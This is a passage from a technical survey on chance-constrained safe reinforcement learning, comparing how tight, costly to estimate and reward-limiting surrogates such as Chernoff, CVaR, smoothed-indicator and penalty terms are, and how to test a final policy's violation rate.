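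The C-PG algorithm also subtracts ωλ²/2 from the Lagrangian, where ω > 0, so that the multiplier converges instead of oscillating. This is equivalent to subtracting (E[C] − d)²/(2ω) from the return whenever the mean cost exceeds the limit. In the one-step problem, where every policy maximises the ordinary Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier of 0.1, the modified problem has a single solution. Its mean cost exceeds the limit by 0.1ω, or 0.01 at ω = 0.1. C-PG therefore introduces its own surrogate, and ω must tend to zero for the solution to reach the true optimum.

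## What a closer approximation costs in samples, stability and reward

Convergence results describe how a surrogate behaves as its parameter tends to a limit, but training uses one finite value at a time and a limited number of trajectories. If the parameter is far from the limit, a conservative surrogate excludes policies that the true constraint allows, so the agent loses reward. Moving the parameter closer to the limit often makes the surrogate or its gradient harder to estimate.

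### How tight the bounds are

Several conservative surrogates replace the indicator of a violation with a function that is never below it. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) treats them as choices of one generating function φ. For any scale a > 0,

P(C > d) ≤ E[φ((C − d)/a)].

The exponential φ(z) = exp(z) gives the Chernoff bound with β = 1/a. The hinge φ(z) = max(0, 1 + z) gives a CVaR-type bound. When costs are non-negative and a = d, the hinge equals C/d, which gives Markov's bound.

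In the running example, where the true violation probability is 1%, a hinge with a ≤ 5 is 0 on runs with cost 0 and 1 + 5/a on runs with cost 10. The bound is 0.01 · (1 + 5/a), which is smallest at a = 5, where it equals 2%. When a > 5, the zero-cost runs also contribute and the bound is 1 − 4.9/a, which rises above 2% as a grows. The best hinge bound is therefore 2%, the same as Markov's.

The best Chernoff bound for the same policy was 19.9%. The bound is the sum of two terms, one for runs with a cost of 10 and one for runs with no cost. If a cost of 10 has probability p below one half, the product of these terms is always p(1 − p), so their smallest sum is 2√(p(1 − p)). The table also includes Cantelli's bound and a second policy, whose ordinary runs have costs just below the limit.

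| Bound | Cost 10 in 1% of runs, otherwise 0 | Cost 5.1 in 1% of runs, otherwise 4 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 1% | 1% |
| Markov | 2% | 80% |
| Best hinge | 2% | 1.1% |
| Cantelli | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Best Chernoff | 19.9% | 2.1% |

The best hinge bound is never looser than the best Chernoff bound. *Two-sided linear chance constraints and extensions* (2015) notes that, up to rescaling, the hinge is the best convex increasing function that stays above the indicator. Because exp(βx) is positive and convex, it never falls below zero or its tangent 1 + βx, so it is always at least as large as the hinge max(0, 1 + βx). At β = 0.46, the exponential counts a run with cost 10 as almost ten violations, while the matching hinge counts it as 3.3. The advantage of the exponential is that it can be computed recursively in the original state, whereas a hinge on the total cost requires the agent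 to track its past cost.

Choosing the best β also takes computation. For a known model with H steps, Marthe and colleagues show that a grid of Hβ_max/(2 log(1 + ε)) values of β brings the Chernoff bound within a factor 1 + ε of its best value, where β_max is the largest β the search must cover. With H = 100, β_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, this means solving about 525 planning problems. Their method needs fewer because the optimal policy changes at only finitely many values of β.

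### How much reward a loose bound can forfeit

Suppose a risky plan has reward 1 and the costs of the running example, while a safe plan has no reward or cost. At δ = 1%, the true constraint allows the risky plan in every run. If the agent uses it in a fraction x of runs, the hinge bound is 0.02x, so x can be at most 0.5. The best Chernoff bound is about 0.2√x, so x can be at most 0.0025, and the agent loses 99.75% of the available reward. At δ = 5%, the agent loses no reward under the hinge bound but still loses about 94% under the Chernoff bound.

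Suppose a surrogate overstates the best policy's violation probability by a factor of k and gives a safe policy a score of zero. The agent can then use the best policy in 1/k of its runs and the safe policy in the rest, so it loses at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the reward that the best policy gains over the safe one. The loss can be larger with the exponential surrogate because it gives a positive score even to runs without any cost.

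The loss is often smaller when safety can be increased gradually. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Deo and Murthy, 2025) covers problems such as how much electricity a distributor must supply as the permitted failure rate δ tends to zero. Deo and Murthy prove that the relative extra cost of a CVaR surrogate vanishes if the uncertain quantities have light tails, meaning that extreme values become rare very quickly. With heavy tails, the CVaR solution remains more expensive by a constant factor.

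The table illustrates this for an operator who must cover random demand. In the normal case, capacity is measured in standard deviations above the mean. In the heavy-tailed case, demand exceeds x with probability 1/x².

| Demand and δ | Capacity under the true constraint | With CVaR | With the best Chernoff bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 10⁻³ | 3.09 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Normal, 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 | 4.95 | 5.26 |
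| Heavy-tailed, 10⁻³ | 31.6 | 63.2 | Infinite |
| Heavy-tailed, 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 2,000 | Infinite |

CVaR adds 9% to the capacity for normally distributed demand at the higher failure rate and 4% at the lower one, but it doubles the capacity for heavy-tailed demand at both rates. These cases are favourable because the operator can add capacity in small amounts. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) notes that in practice CVaR solutions are often too conservative and have significantly worse objective values than solutions from formulations that count violations exactly.

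Deo and Murthy recover most of the loss with a line search that starts from the CVaR solution and produces near-optimal decisions for both kinds of tail. In reinforcement learning, a designer could similarly loosen the surrogate's limit until the measured violation rate approaches δ. Loosening the limit removes slack but does not correct a surrogate that misranks policies, as the entropic risk did with policies A and B.

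### Estimating an exponential average

To enforce an exponential constraint, an algorithm must estimate E[exp(βC)] from sampled runs. The relative variance V of one sample is its variance divided by its squared mean:

V = E[exp(2βC)] / E[exp(βC)]² − 1 = exp(2β(Ent_2β(C) − Ent_β(C))) − 1.

The noise therefore depends on how much the entropic risk rises when β doubles. The average of N runs has a relative standard error of √(V/N), so an error of 10% requires N = 100V. In the running example,

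V = 0.0099 · (exp(10β) − 1)² / (0.99 + 0.01 · exp(10β))².

| β | Average of exp(βC) | V | Runs for a 10% error in the average | Runs for an error of 0.1 in the entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.017 | 0.03 | 3 | 280 |
| 0.5 | 2.47 | 35 | 3,500 | 14,000 |
| 1 | 221 | 98 | 9,800 | 9,800 |

Three runs are enough at β = 0.1 only because the average is so close to 1. They give almost no information about the risk, since a relative error of 10% in the average becomes an error of about 0.1/β in the entropic risk. At β = 0.1 this is about one unit of cost, six times the entropic risk of 0.17. The last column is a fairer comparison because it holds the error in units of cost fixed, and β = 0.5 needs the most runs of the three settings in that column.

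As β grows, the runs with cost 10 dominate the estimate, so V tends to 99, the relative variance of the violation indicator. With a large β, estimating the surrogate therefore takes about as many runs as counting violations directly, and for other cost distributions it can take more. For a normal cost with standard deviation σ, V is exp(β²σ²) − 1. With mean 2, standard deviation 1 and a limit of 5, the best Chernoff bound uses β = 3, and estimating it to within 10% takes about 810,000 runs. This is about eleven times the 74,000 runs needed to estimate the violation probability directly to the same accuracy.

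Sampling can also make a conservative surrogate unsafe. In the running example, 100 runs have a 37% chance of containing no violation, and the estimated entropic risk is then zero for every β. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) describes the same problem for CVaR. With N runs and a tail fraction α, if αN is at most 1, the sample CVaR is the highest observed cost and has no guarantee. It is reliably conservative only when αN is large. With 100 runs and α = 1%, there is a 37% chance that the estimate is 0 when the true CVaR is 10. Granados and Pacheco's numerically stable critic prevents overflow but does not correct for rare runs missing from the data.

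### Sample-complexity bounds for entropic objectives

*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) establishes how many samples an agent needs to optimise an entropic objective in a finite problem. The agent has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The objective applies entropic risk at every step, as the fixed point of Thoppe and colleagues does, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The algorithm samples every state-action pair equally often, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies and solves the estimated model.

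For S states, A actions and an error of at most ε, they prove that any algorithm needs at least

SA/(ε²β²) · exp(|β|/(1 − γ))

samples in the worst case, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Their upper bound for learning the optimal values had twice this exponent. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same algorithm more carefully and removed the factor of two. What remains between their upper bound and the lower bound is a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². For learning a policy, the upper bound has a further factor, the smaller of S and 1/(1 − γ)².

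The table gives the factor that multiplies SA/ε² when γ = 0.99. For expected reward, that factor is about 10⁶. All of these figures omit constant and logarithmic factors, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Size of β | Lower bound | Upper bound, Bahrami and colleagues | Earlier upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 × 10⁴ | 6 × 10⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
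| 0.2 | 1 × 10¹⁰ | 1 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²² |

Doubling β squares the exponential factor. At β = 0.1, the lower bound is of the same order as the requirement for expected reward, but at β = 0.2 it is about 10,000 times as large. No algorithm can avoid this growth, because the lower bound applies to all of them.

Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, study an agent that must play whole episodes of H steps and cannot query a simulator at will. They prove upper and lower bounds on sample complexity that match up to logarithmic factors when ε is small. The bounds contain the factor exp(|β|G_max), where G_max is the largest total reward possible in one episode. For a 1,000-step task with a total reward of at most 1, this factor is exp(|β|) rather than exp(1,000|β|).

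The hard problems in their proof contain a decisive event with a probability of about exp(−|β|H). Such an event is hard to learn about because the agent rarely sees it, yet it is common enough to affect the average substantially. For example, suppose a cost of M occurs with probability exp(−βM) and the cost is otherwise zero. The average exponential is then about 2, and V is about exp(βM)/4. With M = 10 and β = 1, the event occurs in about one run in 22,000, and estimating the average with a relative error of 10% takes about 550,000 runs.

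This growth limits how closely the entropic risk can approach the worst case. For an outcome with probability q = 1%, the earlier lower bound on entropic risk guarantees a value within 10% of the largest cost M only when βM is at least 46, which makes exp(βM) at least about 10²⁰. The three papers' bounds are worst-case results, and a particular problem may be far easier. In the running example, V never exceeds 99. None of the papers includes a separate cost limit, so their bounds do not cover the search for a multiplier.

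### Choosing the smoothing width

A smoothed indicator has a similar trade-off, but mainly in its gradient. Let θ be a policy parameter and D the derivative of a run's cost with respect to θ, which a differentiable model can supply. Replace the indicator with a straight ramp that rises from 0 at d − τ to 1 at d + τ. Its slope is 1/(2τ) inside the band and zero outside, so the estimated gradient from N runs is

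(1/(2Nτ)) · Σ D_i · 1{|C_i − d| ≤ τ}.

Hong and Liu (2010) analyse this estimator in *Pathwise Estimation of Probability Sensitivities Through Terminating or Steady-State Simulations*. If g(y) is the derivative of P(C > y) with respect to θ, the mean of the estimate is the average of g over the band from d − τ to d + τ. The first-order errors on the two sides cancel, which leaves a bias of about bτ², where b = g″(d)/6. The variance is about v/(2Nτ), where v is the density of the cost at the limit times the mean of D² for runs at the limit. The variance grows as τ shrinks because fewer runs fall in the band and each has a larger weight.

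The mean squared error is therefore about

b²τ⁴ + v/(2Nτ),

which is smallest at

τ = (v/(8b²N))^(1/5).

The best width τ scales as N^(−1/5), where N is the number of runs, and the resulting error as N^(−2/5). Halving the best width therefore requires 32 times as many runs, and halving the error requires about 5.7 times as many.

The result depends on several smoothness assumptions:

- The cost of a run is differentiable in θ with probability one, and a small change in θ changes it by at most a proportional amount, with a factor whose mean is finite.
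- The probability P(C ≤ y) has continuous derivatives in both y and θ near the limit.
- For the stated rate, g must also have a second derivative at the limit, and the corresponding average with D² in place of D must be differentiable there.

Costs that count unsafe steps fail these assumptions, and so does the car whose governor holds its speed exactly at the limit.

As an example, let the cost be θ plus standard normal noise, with θ = 2 and a limit of 5. The true gradient is 0.0044. The table shows the estimate from 1,000 runs.

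| τ | Mean of the estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0044 | 0.0149 |
| 0.1 | 0.0045 | 0.0047 |
| 0.44 | 0.0056 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.0397 | 0.0029 |

The formula gives τ ≈ 0.44 as the best width. At τ = 0.01 the estimate is almost unbiased, but about nine batches in ten contain no run within the band, so their gradient is exactly zero. At τ = 2 the estimate has little noise, but its mean is nine times too large.

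If the noise comes from the policy's own random actions, the likelihood-ratio gradient is an unbiased alternative to smoothing. In this example, its standard deviation with 1,000 runs is 0.0038, compared with a total error of 0.0028 for the best smoothed estimate. The likelihood-ratio gradient's error shrinks faster, in proportion to N^(−1/2) for N runs, so smoothing is more accurate only below about 65,000 runs.

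The best width for estimating a gradient is the wrong choice for estimating the probability itself. *A note on kernel density estimators with optimal bandwidths* (2026) points out that the raw observed frequency is the natural estimator of a probability because it is unbiased with the smallest possible variance, while widths proportional to N^(−1/5) are best for a density. This supports SPIL's approach of using its smooth function only for gradients and counting safe runs to check the constraint.

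### Flat constraints and false optima

An accurate surrogate can still make the policy search unstable. When nearly all runs are safe or nearly all are unsafe, the violation probability barely changes with the policy. *Solving Chance-Constrained Problems via a Smooth Sample-Based Nonlinear Approximation* therefore constrains the value at risk, the cost that runs exceed with probability at most δ. This constraint permits the same policies, but the value at risk doesn't flatten out at an upper bound of 1 as a probability does.

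The paper compares constraining the probability with constraining the value at risk by maximising x subject to x² − 2 + ξ ≤ 0 with probability 95%, where ξ is standard normal noise. The search starts at x = 3, where the probability of meeting this requirement is about 10⁻¹². With the probability as the constraint, a standard solver needed 6, 36 and 14 iterations when |x| was limited to 1, 10 and 100, respectively. Without bounds on x, it stopped at a point that broke the constraint. With the value at risk as the constraint, it found the solution in 6 iterations every time.

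When the value at risk is estimated from samples, the sampled run that determines it changes with the policy, which puts kinks in the boundary of the permitted set. A local search can get stuck at these kinks, and larger samples produce more of them. Smoothing removes the kinks. In the paper's experiments, solving the smoothed problem gave better objective values than solving the unsmoothed one exactly. These values also varied less between samples, and the smoothed solutions still met the constraint on new data.

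### Four surrogates in the same learning system

In an early experiment, *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models* (Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts, 2017) compares surrogates while keeping the rest of the algorithm fixed. The algorithm trains a controller with a learned model that predicts a normal distribution over the state at each step. It approximates the probability of a safe run by Q = Π q_t, where q_t is the probability, under the predicted distribution, that the state at step t is safe. It maximises the expected reward plus ξ times a safety term, and checks that Q > 0.9 before trying a policy on the real system.

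The experiment compared four safety terms: Q itself, its logarithm, the sum of the q_t, and smooth exponential penalties around unsafe states. The task was to drive a car through a junction without meeting another car. Each term had 32 training runs, with at most 15 trials per run on the "real" system, which was itself a simulation.

| Safety term | Collisions | Trials | Average task cost | Runs that produced no controller |
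|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, Q | 12 | 327 | 8.75 | 0 |
| Exponential penalties | 8 | 412 | 9.19 | 0 |
| Logarithm of Q | 4 | 166 | 8.78 | 4 |
| Sum of the q_t | 11 | 315 | 9.28 | 6 |

Collisions occurred in 2% to 4% of trials, well below the permitted 10%, so the four versions differ more in reliability than in safety. The version that uses log Q failed in four runs, although log Q has its maximum at the same point as Q. The gradient of log Q is ∇Q/Q, so at Q = 0.01 it is 100 times as large as the gradient of Q. The same weight ξ therefore sets a different balance between safety and reward during the search.

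When perfect safety is impossible, the sum of the safety probabilities can have a different maximum from their product. Over two steps, for example, probabilities of 1 and 0.5 have a larger sum than 0.72 and 0.72 but a smaller product. With 32 runs per version, a difference of six failures to none is unlikely to be due to chance, but four to none could be. Polymenakos and colleagues suggest that both terms made the optimisation harder. They chose Q as their default but used the sum in later tests on room heating and a swimming robot.

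This is a small result for one task and one kind of model. Many later benchmarks compare complete algorithms, which differ in much more than their surrogate. The CarGoal ablation by Moghimi and Ávila Pires is more informative about the surrogate's effect because it kept the same agent and changed the constraint from the mean cost to the mean excess.

### Changing the parameter during training

A designer can start with a setting that gives a strong learning signal and move it towards the true constraint later. *A stochastic approximation method for approximating the efficient frontier* reviews optimisation methods that replace a chance constraint with a sequence of increasingly accurate smooth functions. If every function overestimates the indicator, each solution is feasible and later ones are better. One of these methods converges to a stationary point with probability one if the violation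 probability is differentiable. Another has only a local guarantee under relatively strong assumptions, and neither result rules out a poor stationary point.

The sample size limits how quickly τ can shrink. Hong and Liu require τ → 0 and Nτ → ∞ for their gradient estimate to converge, so the number of runs inside the band has to keep growing. In the normal example, a learner with 1,000 runs per update should not go far below τ = 0.44, and τ = 0.22 needs about 32,000 runs. If the batch size is fixed, reducing τ further eventually adds more error from noise than it removes from bias.

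Polymenakos and colleagues instead adjust a penalty weight, ξ. If the model predicts that a new policy is too dangerous, the algorithm raises ξ and searches again without running the policy. If the policy is safer than necessary, the algorithm runs it and lowers ξ. They compared this rule with fixed-weight exponential penalties in 48 training runs on the junction task.

| Weight ξ | Collisions / trials | Average task cost |
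|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 614 / 720 | 5.06 |
| Fixed at 10 | 32 / 720 | 9.87 |
| Fixed at 20 | 81 / 720 | 9.96 |
| Adaptive | 30 / 526 | 8.89 |

Raising the fixed weight from 10 to 20 more than doubled the collisions, so a stricter surrogate did not always produce a safer policy. The adaptive rule had a slightly higher collision rate than the best fixed weight (5.7% against 4.4%) but a lower task cost, and it did not need the right weight in advance. In the swimming-robot task, the policy trained with the adaptive rule broke the joint-angle limits in one episode out of ten on average, the permitted rate.

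Polymenakos and colleagues recommend starting with a high weight and lowering it, the reverse of gradual tightening. The better direction depends on where training happens. On a physical robot, early violations cause damage, so it makes sense to start strictly, as Sootla and colleagues do with their budget schedule. In a simulator, only the final policy matters, and a looser start gives the agent more freedom to find rewarding behaviour.

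### Checking the final policy

The designer can test the final policy directly, whatever surrogate and schedule were used to train it. The designer fixes the policy, including any randomness in its actions, runs N new trajectories and counts those that break the true limit. If the true violation probability is δ, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − δ)^N. For δ = 1%, this falls below 5% at N = 299, so 299 runs without a violation show with 95% confidence that the violation probability is below 1%. If the designer decides beforehand to allow one violation, the test needs 473 runs.

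To pass the 299-run test reliably, a policy needs a true violation probability well below 1%. At 0.1% it passes about 74% of the time, and at exactly 1% it passes only 5% of the time. The policy in the running example would have about ten violations in 1,000 runs, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.7% on its violation probability. That is low enough for δ = 2% but not for δ = 1%.

The same runs can test an expected-cost constraint. With 1,000 runs of this policy, the sampling margin from Lim and Yoo adds about 0.17 to the mean cost of 0.1, for a total of about 0.27, far below the limit of 5.

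The trajectories must be new because optimisation favours policies that look safe on the data used for training. Deo and Murthy demonstrate this in a transport problem with 1,000 samples. When they optimised decisions directly on the samples, the solutions fell well short of the required reliability for every target failure rate below 1%. Even with much stricter targets, the true failure rate never dropped below 1 in 1,000.

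Choosing between saved policies by their test results causes the same bias. If a designer tests 20 policies on 100 separate runs each, and every policy has a violation probability of 1%, at least one will almost certainly have a clean record. The designer should then test the chosen policy on new runs, or allow for the 20 comparisons by requiring 597 clean runs from each policy.

Verifying a δ as small as 10⁻⁶ takes about three million runs with no failures. Deo and Murthy show that decisions can be extrapolated to failure rates far below 1/N if the tail of the distribution has a sufficiently regular shape, but the data cannot fully confirm that assumption so far into the tail. The test also covers only the environment that produced the runs, so a policy that passes in simulation may fail more often on a real robot.
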